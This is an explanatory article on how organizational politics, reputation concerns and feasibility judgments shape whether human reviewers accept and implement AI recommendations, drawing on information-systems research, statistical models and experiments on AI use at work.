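# How organizational politics filter which AI recommendations are implemented

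## How an AI recommendation becomes a decision, or does not

Many organizations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems as advisers. One system forecasts demand and proposes how much stock to order; another reads a patient's record and proposes a change of dose. An *AI recommendation* is an action that an AI system proposes and that takes effect only if a person accepts it. That person may consider whether the advice is right, but also has colleagues who guard budgets, run departments and answer for mistakes, and the advice will suit some of them better than others. Pursuing such interests in a decision is usually called organizational politics, and research going back to the 1970s suggests that it affects which proposals are accepted. If it affects AI recommendations in the same way, their approval depends partly on how well they suit the people involved, as well as on whether they are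 right.

Validated tools often stall before they reach routine use. Preti, in *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare Organizations*, cites more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list for routine use, yet describes AI's spread into daily hospital work as slow and uneven. Preti points to money, older computer systems, complex workflows, regulation and doctors' demand for outputs they can interpret. Politics is therefore one of several possible explanations when a tool stalls.

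### The four stages

Suppose a grocery distributor runs three regional warehouses, and each warehouse manager orders the chilled food for that region. An AI forecasting system recommends that a single central desk place all the chilled orders, estimating that the company would throw away a fifth less food without missing more deliveries. A recommendation is *correct* if following it would serve the organization's stated goal better than not following it. If the estimate is accurate and the company's stated goal is to cut waste while keeping deliveries reliable, this recommendation is correct. Somebody still has to notice it, somebody has to accept it, and other people then have to carry it out and keep it up.

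The first step is noticing the proposal. It sits deep in a weekly file, which a planning analyst summarizes in one page for the operations director. The analyst remembers that the director designed the regional ordering scheme, and leaves the proposal out. Nobody has rejected it, and no record shows that the director had a choice.

Suppose instead that the analyst includes it. The director then carries out *human review*, the step at which a person with authority accepts, changes or rejects an AI recommendation. Rejecting the central desk, or trying it in only one region, would be an *override*, a decision that departs from the AI recommendation. The director formally decides alone, but the three warehouse managers can make trouble for a director who approves the desk, because chilled ordering is their *turf*, the decisions a group regards as its own. The proposal probably needs a *champion*,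 a person inside the organization who promotes a tool or proposal and risks their reputation on it. Here that might be a head of logistics who argues for the desk in front of the other directors and will look foolish if it fails.

The director approves the recommendation. The managers must now send sales figures to the central desk every night, and their buyers must stop placing orders. But the figures arrive late, and the buyers mark half of their usual orders as emergencies and place them anyway. The food comes in much as it did before, despite the approval recorded in the minutes.

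Even if the buyers cooperate, the new arrangement has to last. The desk works well for five months, and then the head of logistics leaves. One region's shelves run empty during a hot week, and its manager asks to take back the ordering for the summer. By winter all three managers are ordering for themselves again, though nobody ever decided in a meeting to end the scheme. The company never implemented the proposal, because *implementation* means carrying out the recommended action and keeping it up, not merely agreeing to it.

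Most records cover only acceptance, which makes political filtering hard to measure. For example, clinical decision support software gives clinicians patient-specific alerts or advice at the point of care, and it can log each alert that a doctor overrides. Such a log contains nothing about advice that someone filtered out earlier, and little about actions that staff agreed to and then let lapse. A low override rate may mean that the advice was good, or that unwelcome advice never reached the doctor.

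Low *palatability* stopped the central desk at each point. A recommendation's palatability is how welcome it is to the people who can block it, given its effect on their standing, workload, authority and exposure to blame. Those people change from stage to stage. The director stood to lose some standing as the designer of the old scheme, the managers stood to lose authority, and the buyers faced extra work and a smaller job. So a proposal that pleases the director can still be blocked by people of much lower rank.

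### What counts as political selection

*Political selection* occurs when equally correct recommendations are more or less likely to be accepted depending on how palatable they are. The warehouse company, for example, might receive a second recommendation that would save as much food and keep deliveries as reliable as the central desk would, but would leave the ordering with the regional managers and give them better forecasts. If the company adopts that plan instead of the central desk, and the only relevant difference is who places the orders, the selection is political. The term describes a pattern across recommendations, which can arise without anyone scheming.

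Several other things can produce a bad decision about good advice, or a good decision that merely looks political from outside.

| Explanation | What people do | What would reveal it in the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Political selection | They accept or refuse equally correct advice according to how welcome it is | The company adopts an equally good plan that leaves the managers in charge |
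| Algorithm aversion | They give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants | The director would accept the same plan, on the same evidence, from a human consultant |
| Automation bias | They give an automated system's advice more weight than its accuracy warrants | The director approves a faulty plan that a short check would have exposed |
| Inertia | They stay with present practice because it is present practice | The company also neglects improvements that would cost nobody anything |
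| Disagreement about facts | They hold different beliefs about what the action would do | A fair trial of the central desk would change the managers' minds |

Inertia is the easiest of these to mistake for politics. Keen (1980), in *Information Systems and Organizational Change*, a working paper published in *Communications of the ACM* in January 1981, used the phrase "social inertia" for the experience of pushing hard and seeing nothing happen. Three of the four causes Keen gave would slow down a correct AI recommendation even in a company where nobody stood to lose by it: information plays only a small part in how organizations decide, people reason from experience and simplify, and complex organizations change in small steps. Only the fourth is political. Data give influence to whoever holds them, so a system that redistributes data affects the interests of particular groups.

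Preti analyzed 1.5 million AI treatment recommendations in kidney care across ten countries. The strongest and most consistent predictors of acceptance were agreement with clinical guidelines and with the physician's earlier treatment. This looks like habit and professional training, but physicians may also stay close to guidelines because doing so makes them easier to defend when a patient does badly. Acceptance figures alone cannot separate the two motives.

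Honest disagreement can look like politics. *Intraorganizational Decision Processes Influencing the EDP Staff Budget*, an early study of how managers set the salary budget of a data-processing department, found less bargaining than it had predicted. There was conflict and apparent politics, but both seemed to come from differing judgments about what superiors expected. People can also disagree about which standard to apply. *In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?*, a recent case study of a European airline, traced the choice between handing a task to AI and keeping people involved partly to two ways of judging a system. One stressed calculation and repeatable performance, and the other stressed whether an output suited the situation and who was accountable for it. When colleagues disagree about the goal, they will also disagree about what counts as correct, which makes the test for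 political selection much less useful.

Motive also does not settle whether selection is political. Keen saw only a fine line between honest resistance to a misguided project and selfish sabotage of a necessary one, and left the distinction to each person's conscience. Keen also cited research by Dearborn and Simon in which even senior executives adopted their own department's perspective. A warehouse manager may sincerely believe, partly because of the job, that local buyers know the local weather best. Such sincere beliefs still produce political selection if they consistently favor welcome options over equally correct unwelcome ones.

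### Origins in the study of computer systems

Researchers were studying the politics of technology in organizations long before present-day AI. Andrew Pettigrew, a British sociologist, observed managers as they chose computers. His book *The Politics of Organizational Decision-Making* (1973) treated the choice as a contest over power as well as a technical question. His journal article *The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process* (1975) covers four computer purchase decisions in one large English organization between 1957 and 1968. Several suppliers competed for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million, and they had unequal access to the people with power in the firm.

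The central figure in this work is the gatekeeper, a person through whom information must pass to reach the decision-makers. Pettigrew found that a well-placed manager could filter that information to tilt a purchase toward a preferred choice that fit their own political position. In the warehouse case, the planning analyst is the gatekeeper. The finding concerns how a choice was made, and the machine a gatekeeper prefers may still be the right one for the firm.

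Keen catalogued the tactics of "counterimplementation", deliberate moves to stop a system from taking hold once a project is under way. He borrowed from the political scientist Eugene Bardach, who had described carrying out new laws as a set of games. Open opposition is risky and seldom necessary, because delay and token cooperation are usually enough. In the Territory game, a department insists that the work belongs to it. In Bardach's Pile On, opponents praise the idea and then add aims to it until it fails.

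Keen's best example of Pile On comes from a US state whose legislators had attached a teacher-accountability requirement to a school finance bill. The education department, which sided with the teachers' unions, proposed six comprehensive programs, each of which needed more data. It then held about 30 public meetings called "The Search for Consensus", which produced 44 accountability measures, and the program failed. Analysts who thought better data served everyone found the episode puzzling.

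Politics can push bad proposals through as well as hold good ones back. In another tactic, the Reputation game, a manager sponsors an advanced new system, takes credit as a bold innovator, and moves to another post before the project collapses. Keen did not assume that the people who block proposals are usually wrong: "Many innovations are dumb ideas." The paper's evidence consists of cases and Keen's own field observation, which show that these tactics exist but not how often they decide the result.

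*Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980) uses the political view to predict who will resist a management information system (MIS), software that supplies managers with figures. Markus defined power as the ability to get one's way against opposition. The method compares who holds power before a system arrives with who would hold it if everyone used the system exactly as its designers intended. People are likely to resist the system if they would lose power and accept it if they would gain power. Resistance should grow with the size of the loss, but it should be weaker when the power passes to a superior than to a peer, because a superior's claim to it seems more legitimate. Control over data should matter more than access to it, so a group may fight a system that gives it more information than it had before.

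The main illustration is a financial system at a large chemical and energy company. Accountants in each division had kept their own transaction records and sent summaries to headquarters, so they could explain odd results before anyone else saw them. The new system put every transaction into one database controlled by the corporate accountants, who could look into a division's figures at any time. The corporate accountants were delighted, but one divisional accountant complained in a memo that it had become "a system that is running people rather than people utilizing the system". Another division kept its old manual ledgers alongside the new system for two years, until somebody took them away. This doubled the recording work, and the division blamed the new system whenever the two sets of books disagreed.

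The pattern fits the prediction, but also other explanations. The complaints probably had some substance, because two task forces recommended technical changes to make the system more efficient and the data-processing department made them. Markus conceded that technical faults and a lack of user participation could each explain the resistance, but argued that neither could explain what happened before the design began or after the first protests.

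*Implementation Politics* (Markus, 1981) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It describes a planning system, backed by top management, that was installed in two plants of the same division. One plant adopted it readily and the other resisted it. Poor software cannot fully explain that difference, but the system may have suited one plant's work better. In that case, the plants differed in how correct the system was for them as well as in their politics.

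All three studies examined whole computer systems, which are much larger than a single AI recommendation. One recommendation threatens people less than a new database does, so they have less reason to fight it, but it is also much easier to stop. The divisional accountants had to keep duplicate books for two years to resist their system, whereas a reviewer can stop a recommendation with a click, or by not reading it.

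### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about political selection has five parts:

1. Whether an organization implements an AI recommendation depends on champions, credit, turf and blame: on who promotes it, who gains standing from it, whose decisions it takes over, and who answers for it if it goes wrong.
2. Champions, credit, turf and blame track correctness only weakly.
3. Human review therefore selects partly for palatability.
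4. Organizations count on human review as a safeguard against wrong or harmful AI advice, and so do lawmakers who require human oversight of some AI systems.
5. The safeguard is therefore weaker than it looks, and it fails in predictable places.

A reader can accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion. People defend areas of work they know well, so the warehouse managers' hostility to a central desk might be good evidence that the desk would fail. If such opposition were generally good evidence, politics would be a rough test of quality, and premise 2 would be false. The conclusion also depends on how much "partly" means in premise 3, since a slight lean toward welcome advice would leave review most of its value.

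Premise 5 covers two kinds of failure with different consequences. A reviewer may reject correct advice because it hurts the reviewer's own group, and the organization then loses a benefit, such as a one-fifth cut in food waste. Or a reviewer may approve wrong advice because it brings credit or saves work, which is the error the safeguard exists to catch. Rejecting correct advice is also dangerous when the advice is a warning, as when the forecasting system recommends destroying a batch of chilled food that a manager has already promised to customers.

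## Palatability and correctness as two separate tests

The harm that political selection does depends on how much weight reviewers give to palatability. A simple acceptance rule makes this easier to see. Suppose a reviewer accepts a recommendation whenever

*a*·*C* + *b*·*P* + noise > *T*

Here *C* is the strength of the evidence that the recommendation is correct, and *P* is how palatable the recommendation is. The weights *a* and *b* are how much *C* and *P* matter to the reviewer. Noise is random influences, such as a rushed afternoon, and *T* is the threshold score a recommendation needs. Political selection means that *b* is not zero.

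When palatability has little influence on the reviewer (small *b*), it decides only the close calls. As *b* grows, the reviewer accepts welcome advice on weaker evidence and demands stronger evidence for unwelcome advice. In the extreme case, the reviewer accepts all the welcome advice and rejects the rest. If palatability is unrelated to correctness, such a review doesn't improve quality, because the accepted advice is right no more often than the AI system's output as a whole.

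A change in *T*, by contrast, affects all advice alike. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes an AI system that recommends how to divide up work. Staff might be free to question its recommendations while a manager decides, or the recommendations might become defaults that employees must justify overriding. Making them defaults lowers the threshold for both welcome and unwelcome assignments. Algorithm aversion can raise the threshold for anything an algorithm proposes, regardless of whom it suits.

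Opposition based on knowledge of the work, as the warehouse managers' might be, belongs under *C* rather than *P*. So does concern for other people. Some participants in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) worried that AI would miss something about a person's situation that a human would catch. In a hospital whose goal is good care, that worry is about correctness.

### A worked example

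Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 700 are correct. Half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones are palatable, so palatability does not indicate correctness. The organization implements everything its reviewers accept. The table uses invented figures to compare a political reviewer with an impartial one.

| Recommendations | In the pool | Political reviewer accepts | Impartial reviewer accepts |
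|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and welcome | 350 | 280 (80%) | 175 (50%) |
| Correct and unwelcome | 350 | 70 (20%) | 175 (50%) |
| Wrong and welcome | 150 | 75 (50%) | 45 (30%) |
| Wrong and unwelcome | 150 | 15 (10%) | 45 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 440 | 440 |
| Correct, out of all | 700 (70%) | 350 (79.5%) | 350 (79.5%) |

The political reviewer improves accuracy somewhat, since 79.5% of the implemented recommendations are correct, compared with 70% of the pool. But the organization does not implement 350 correct recommendations, 280 of which are unwelcome, and 75 of the 90 incorrect recommendations it does implement are welcome.

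The impartial reviewer accepts half of the correct recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, regardless of who likes them. The totals are exactly the same as the other reviewer's, and only the mix of accepted recommendations differs. A company that tracked only how much advice its reviewers accepted and how often that advice worked could not tell the two reviewers apart.

Many studies of AI advice would also miss the difference between the two reviewers. According to *(De)Noise* (2024), most measure how readily people take advice overall, correct or incorrect advice, or advice that favors a particular decision. Only the last measure could separate the reviewers. For example, people are more likely to follow advice to grant a defendant bail than advice to deny it. That would count as political selection only if both kinds of advice were equally sound and people followed one more often because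 it was more welcome.

The political reviewer in the table gives much more weight to palatability than to correctness, even though the reviewer's overall accuracy looks respectable. The odds of acceptance are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. Being welcome multiplies those odds by 16 for correct recommendations and by 9 for wrong ones. Being correct multiplies them by only 4 for welcome recommendations and 2.25 for unwelcome ones.

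The totals match partly because the impartial reviewer is a slightly weaker judge of evidence. A reviewer who judged evidence as well as the political reviewer but ignored palatability would do better than both. When palatability is unrelated to correctness, giving it weight has the same effect on accuracy as adding noise.

### What accepted advice can reveal

Welcome and unwelcome recommendations in the pool are equally likely to be correct, but among the recommendations the political reviewer accepts, 82.4% of the unwelcome ones are correct, against 78.9% of the welcome ones. The reviewer's selection creates this gap. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024) illustrates the effect with a college that admits students for either academic or athletic excellence. Even if the two talents are unrelated in the population, they are negatively related among the students, because an applicant who is weak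 in one needs the other to get in. Similarly, an unwelcome recommendation usually needs strong evidence to get past a political reviewer.

Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, worked out exactly when this happens for traits that an item either has or lacks. They multiply the acceptance rate for items with both traits by the rate for items with neither, then divide by the product of the rates for items with only the first trait and items with only the second. If the traits are unrelated in the pool, a result below 1 means they are negatively related among accepted items. For the political reviewer, the result is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

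The same calculation with rejection rates gives 0.45, a stronger negative relation. Correct recommendations make up 67% of the unwelcome advice that the political reviewer rejects, compared with 48% of the welcome advice the reviewer rejects. An organization that audits rejected advice would therefore do well to start with the unwelcome recommendations.

Being welcome and being correct are not always negatively related among accepted recommendations. If the political reviewer accepted only 30% of the wrong welcome recommendations instead of 50%, the result for accepted items would rise to 1.33. Accepted welcome advice would then be right more often than accepted unwelcome advice, even though the reviewer still favored welcome advice. Nguyen and colleagues proved that when both traits make an item more likely to be accepted, the relation must be negative among the accepted items, the rejected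 items, or both.

Success rates alone are poor evidence of a double standard. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, studied this problem in bank lending and police searches. If one group of borrowers repays more often than another, the bank may have held that group to a stricter standard, or the group may contain more very safe borrowers. In their example, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, yet 71% of borrowers in one group repay, compared with 64% in the other.

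Their solution is to look for a lower approval rate together with a higher success rate among those approved. They proved that a group with both faces a higher bar, provided that the two groups meet a statistical condition, which is roughly that good cases are about as hard to tell from bad ones in both groups. The political reviewer shows both signs. It accepted 17% of unwelcome recommendations and 71% of welcome ones, and the unwelcome ones it accepted had a success rate 3.5 percentage points higher. However, it accepted only 85 unwelcome recommendations, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

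The condition may also fail for AI advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI system's conclusion became less likely to scrutinize its reasoning. If reviewers examine unwelcome advice more closely, they will be better at telling good from bad among unwelcome recommendations than among welcome ones. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which such a difference produces both signs even though everyone faces the same standard. The selection would still be political, since equally correct advice could be treated differently depending on how welcome it was, but the remedy would be to check welcome advice more closely.

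### When composition affects safety

The organization would gain as much from the political reviewer as from the impartial one if every recommendation mattered equally and the pool never changed. Suppose, though, that 50 of the 350 correct unwelcome recommendations are serious warnings, such as advice to destroy a contaminated batch of food. The political reviewer accepts 10 of these warnings, and the impartial reviewer accepts 25. The political reviewer still accepts the same total number of correct recommendations because it accepts 105 more correct welcome ones than the impartial reviewer does, but those might be small changes to order sizes.

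Political selection therefore harms safety when unwelcome advice tends to have the most at stake. Serious warnings are often unwelcome because they interrupt work and may expose somebody's mistake. If unwelcome advice were mostly trivial, the political reviewer could be the safer of the two.

Political review also harms safety when more of the wrong advice becomes welcome, which could happen if AI systems learn what gets accepted. If all 300 wrong recommendations in the example became welcome, the political reviewer would accept 150 of them instead of 90, while the impartial reviewer would still accept 90.

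### Does feasibility belong to correctness?

A manager may reject advice because the staff would not carry it out. Management research has long held that a decision needs staff support to succeed. *Importance of Commitment*, from Decision Making for Leaders, notes that many high-quality decisions have failed for lack of support, and likens this need to what Professor Maier called a decision's "acceptance requirement". *Some Factors Involved in Determining Total Decision Success* linked success to both the quality of a decision and its implementation, which depended partly on avoiding conflicts of interest. If a decision cannot succeed without support, the manager's rejection might be a judgment about correctness.

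Staff dislike of a recommendation is sometimes a clear sign that it is wrong. A school district replaced its 730 bus routes with 600 that a contractor had generated using AI, reportedly causing a "transportation disaster". *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argued that such a cut would make the average route over 15% longer, and some routes much worse, so it was no surprise that the drivers hated it. If the drivers could not finish those routes on time, the plan was wrong for the district, and their dislike was good evidence of that.

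Staff who could carry out a recommendation but would refuse are a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates a similar problem about a single person with the case of Professor Procrastinate. A student asks the professor to review a paper. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. But if she agrees, she will in fact never write it, and the student will get no offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. Actualists hold that she should decline, because she *would* not write the review if she agreed. Possibilists hold that she should agree, because she *could* write it.

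The warehouse director may face the same ranking. A central desk with cooperative buyers would be best, regional ordering second best, and a central desk that the buyers undermine worst. A director who expects the buyers to undermine the desk has a good reason to reject it. But the director does not control the buyers the way the professor controls her own work. The company as a whole is more like the professor, since its own staff would spoil the plan. So the director's rejection can be sensible even though the company is selecting politically.

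A recommendation can be tested for correctness by asking whether it would serve the organization's goal if people did what could reasonably be expected of them. On this test, what staff are able to do bears on correctness, while their willingness to do it bears on palatability. This is more useful than counting unwillingness as part of correctness, which would make any recommendation that staff disliked enough to sabotage incorrect, so that blocking it could never be political. Willingness still matters to anyone designing an AI adviser, because *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) argues that people's partial adherence can change what the system should recommend.

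Boston's public schools show how hard it can be to separate palatability from correctness. In December 2017 the city's school committee approved new start times based on an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The new schedule would have cut the share of teenagers with early high school starts from 74% to 6%. Parents objected loudly, and the district dropped the plan in less than a month, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019). The district kept the same team's bus-routing algorithm, which removed 50 buses without lengthening rides or walks to stops.

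The contrast looks political, because the new start times created losers and the new routes created few. Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the MIT team, said that those who favored the status quo had the most to lose. But parents also argued, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017), that sending younger children home earlier would shift the cost of after-school care to families. The superintendent acknowledged that the changes disrupted family schedules more than the district had intended. If the plan underestimated those costs, the parents' objection was partly about correctness.

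Suppose a manager rejects a new shift schedule because it would cause a damaging strike. The decision may be wise, but the threat of a strike does not show that the schedule is incorrect. *Justice for we but not for me* (2009), a blog post about the philosopher G. A. Cohen, discusses a similar case. Paying a ransom is often prudent, but the kidnapper cannot claim that justice requires the payment. To show that the schedule is incorrect, the workers would need a separate objection, such as that the shifts are dangerously long. Unlike kidnappers, strikers withhold only their own labor, so a strike may be legitimate even against a correct schedule.

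Organizations can openly consider whether a proposal has support without treating that support as evidence that it is correct. *Qualitative Evidence Synthesis (QES) for Guidelines* describes how World Health Organization panels judge effectiveness, resource use, acceptability, feasibility and equity as separate criteria. The panel behind *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations for the Appropriate Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on childhood allergies, could make a strong recommendation on evidence of only moderate certainty if the benefits clearly outweighed the harms, the action was feasible and the people affected found it highly acceptable. Because such a panel weighs acceptability openly, a doctor can challenge that judgment separately from the medical evidence.

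## What following an AI does to a person's reputation

A recommendation that affects no one's budget or authority can still be unwelcome, because accepting it may make a person look unnecessary. Suppose a warehouse buyer plans to order 400 crates of yogurt and the forecasting system recommends 250. If the buyer switches to the system's figure whenever the two differ, the manager may start to wonder why the company pays for a buyer. Overriding the system now and then would suggest that the buyer has information the forecast is missing.

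### Overriding to look skilled

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, used a mathematical model to show that even a fully rational worker would sometimes give in to this temptation. The worker forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen:

1. The worker has either high or low skill, with equal probability. The worker knows which, but the manager does not.
2. The worker receives a private signal about the outcome. It is right with probability *v*<sub>H</sub> for a high-skill worker and *v*<sub>L</sub> for a low-skill one. Both beat a coin toss, and *v*<sub>H</sub> is larger.
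3. An algorithm makes its own forecast, which both the worker and the manager see. It is right with probability *α*, which lies between *v*<sub>L</sub> and *v*<sub>H</sub>.
4. The worker announces a forecast.
5. Everyone sees the outcome, and the manager revises the estimated chance that the worker has high skill.

The worker cares only about raising that estimate, because future pay depends on it. Without the algorithm, the manager can judge workers only by their accuracy, so workers of both kinds do best by reporting their own signals honestly.

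The firm would get the most accurate forecasts if low-skill workers always repeated the algorithm's forecast and high-skill workers always reported their own signals. Weitzner proved that this arrangement cannot be an equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own behavior. If the manager expected low-skill workers never to override the algorithm, the manager would be 100% certain that any worker who did was high-skill, even if the override turned out wrong. For a worker who followed the algorithm and was right, the manager's estimate of the chance of high skill would be only *v*<sub>H</sub>/(1 + *v*<sub>H</sub>), which is always below 50%. So every low-skill worker would start overriding too.

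In the one equilibrium where the manager can still learn something about skill from forecasts, high-skill workers always report their own signals. Low-skill workers whose signal conflicts with the algorithm's forecast follow the algorithm with probability *γ* and otherwise override it. Overriding makes them look skilled but also makes them more likely to be wrong, and at the equilibrium value of *γ* these two effects cancel out.

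How much accuracy the firm loses depends on how often its workers and the algorithm are right. In Weitzner's example, low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. The low-skill workers follow the algorithm in only about 1.5% of the cases where they disagree with it. Forecasts are right 58.5% of the time on average, practically the same as without the algorithm. The algorithm alone would be right 60% of the time, and forecasts would be right 61% of the time if workers used it efficiently.

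That is an extreme case, because the algorithm is only slightly better than the low-skill workers. If low-skill workers are 55% accurate, the algorithm 80% and high-skill workers 90%, the same equations imply that low-skill workers follow the algorithm in about 54% of conflicts. Average accuracy is then about 79%, up from 72.5% without the algorithm but below the 85% that efficient use would achieve.

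Weitzner also found that low-skill workers override an algorithm more often when it is less accurate, even if it is still more accurate than they are. One reason is that overriding a weaker algorithm is less likely to lead to a visible mistake. The other is that high-skill workers disagree with a weaker algorithm more often, which makes disagreement a better sign of skill. For example, a worker who is right 90% of the time disagrees with an 80%-accurate algorithm on 26% of forecasts and with a 60%-accurate one on 42%.

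These workers reject correct advice to protect their standing, which is both algorithm aversion and political selection. They are not biased against machines. Weitzner notes that the same reasoning applies to any forecast that both the worker and the manager can see, so these workers would override a human consultant too.

### An experiment with visible AI use

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether people use AI less when someone who can rehire them is watching. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labor market, for a 30-minute job that paid $10. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. After choosing an answer, the worker saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. The workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

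A human resources (HR) specialist then scored the workers, and about 30% of them received an offer to repeat the job for $20. Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see and told the workers about it in advance.

| Condition | What the specialist saw | Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Accuracy only | 30.5% | 79.1% |
| Public | Accuracy and how often the worker switched | 26.5% | 76.3% |
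| Public with reassurance | The same, plus an assurance that all the workers had good track records | 25.9% | 76.5% |

In all three conditions, workers knew the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be in another session of the same AI-assisted task. They had no stated reason to avoid the AI, but visibility reduced switching from 30.5% to 26.2% across the two public groups combined, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

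Workers in the public groups spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog simulated canceling 14% of the private group's switches at random, accuracy fell by about as much as it had because of visibility.

The reassurance made no difference. Almog had expected it to help, reasoning that workers with a known track record have less to prove. Some workers said the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

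To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose one quality to highlight in feedback for future employers. The public groups expected this feedback to reveal whether they had used the AI more than average, and 25.8% of them chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% of the private group. But Almog had also warned the public groups that heavy AI use might worry employers and that their choice could help ease that worry, which may explain some of the difference.

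The workers' fear of a penalty was realistic, at least if evaluators think like workers. Almog had 93 returning workers, who had just done the job under observation themselves, rate 20 profiles of other workers. They had a financial incentive to favor those who would be most accurate in the next session. Each percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36. Three extra switches to the AI's answer therefore hurt a profile slightly more than one wrong answer.

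Weitzner's model does not fully explain this penalty. It assumes that some workers are better than the algorithm, but no worker in Almog's experiment was more accurate unaided than the AI. Evaluators may have drawn the weaker inference that, of two workers with the same final accuracy, the one who switched less often probably got more answers right unaided. Switching less is then a real sign of skill, although unaided skill mattered less in a job that came with AI help.

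The workers' reputations were not at risk when the AI agreed with their first answers, because the specialist saw only how often they changed their answers. Similarly, the warehouse buyer who already planned to order 400 crates risks their reputation by following the system if it recommends 250, but not if it recommends 400. Concern for reputation therefore mainly discourages reviewers from following advice that contradicts them, which is the only advice that could improve their decisions.

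People also have reasons other than money to avoid using AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) describes an experiment in which 220 people did a similar task and then joined a short video call to learn whether they had earned a bonus. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. The comparison didn't affect their pay, but they used the AI 4.5 percentage points less, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. In Weitzner's model, a guaranteed long-term wage would make workers willing to use the algorithm efficiently, but the video-call result suggests that embarrassment could still stop some of them.

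### How managers and colleagues judge AI users

Other researchers have measured the penalty directly, mostly for people who use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users that way. An earlier poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), describes a hiring task in which participants' choices had real consequences. Participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

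Doctors also judge colleagues who use AI to be less skilled. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave each of 276 clinicians one of three descriptions of a physician and asked them to rate the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 for a physician who used no AI, 4.99 for one who used it to verify decisions, and 3.79 for one who used it as the main decision-making tool. The same clinicians tended to agree that generative AI improves accuracy. They may have reasoned that a physician who relies on AI is less capable without it, which could be true even if the patients are better off.

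The largest drop comes from six studies that Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker published in *The Leadership Quarterly*, described in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 392 managers decided whether to rely on a worker's report of how long it had taken to write a social media post. They did not see the post, only the result of a software check on whether the worker had written it, generated it with AI or copied it from someone else. The predicted probability that a manager would rely on the report was 68% if the worker had written the post, 24% if AI had generated it and 11% if the worker had copied it.

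These figures measure trust in a report of time spent, though they are often quoted as levels of trust in general. A manager might reasonably suspect that someone who generated a post in seconds would exaggerate the time it took, without thinking any less of the post. The payoffs could also turn a modest loss of trust into a large change in behavior. A manager earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report, nothing for relying on an exaggerated one, and $1.00 for paying to check, so relying made financial sense only if the report was at least two-thirds likely to be honest. If many managers put the chance near two-thirds, a small doubt would have changed their choice.

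According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people criticize AI use much less for practical work, such as writing code or organizing schedules, than for tasks that express care for others. Stock orders are closer to practical work. But sorting blurred images is also practical work, and the evaluators in Almog's experiment still penalized AI use.

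### Who gets credit when the advice is right

Weitzner's equations also imply how a rational manager would divide up credit. Take the case in which low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 80% and high-skill workers 90%. The manager starts out thinking that the worker has a 50% chance of being high-skill, and revises this according to what happens:

| Worker's forecast | Manager's estimate if it was right | Manager's estimate if it was wrong |
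|---|---|---|
| Same as the algorithm's | 53% | 12% |
| Different from the algorithm's | 78% | 33% |

Agreeing with an algorithm that turns out to be right does almost nothing for a worker's reputation, since a low-skill worker could have done the same. Disagreeing with the algorithm and being right helps far more. Agreeing with the algorithm when it is wrong does the most damage, because high-skill workers rarely make the same mistake as the algorithm. In real organizations, blame may work differently if people can use the algorithm as an excuse.

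There is some evidence that people withhold credit in this way. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code. Reviewers who believed that another engineer had written it with AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, with larger penalties for women and older workers. Since the code was identical, its quality can't explain the difference. The lower ratings could reflect a fair guess about what the engineer could do alone, but that would not explain why women and older workers were marked down more.

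It is less clear who gets the credit the user loses. It might go to the tool's maker, or to the person who brought the tool into the organization. If the warehouse company cuts its food waste, for example, the head of logistics may get the praise for choosing the forecasting system, while the buyers who followed it get none. The head of logistics would then want the buyers to follow the system's advice more often, but they would gain little by doing so.

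### Concealed AI use

People who fear a penalty for using AI can also hide that they used it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. People who admitted using AI were trusted less. But AZPM reports that trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so hiding it helps only if nobody finds out.

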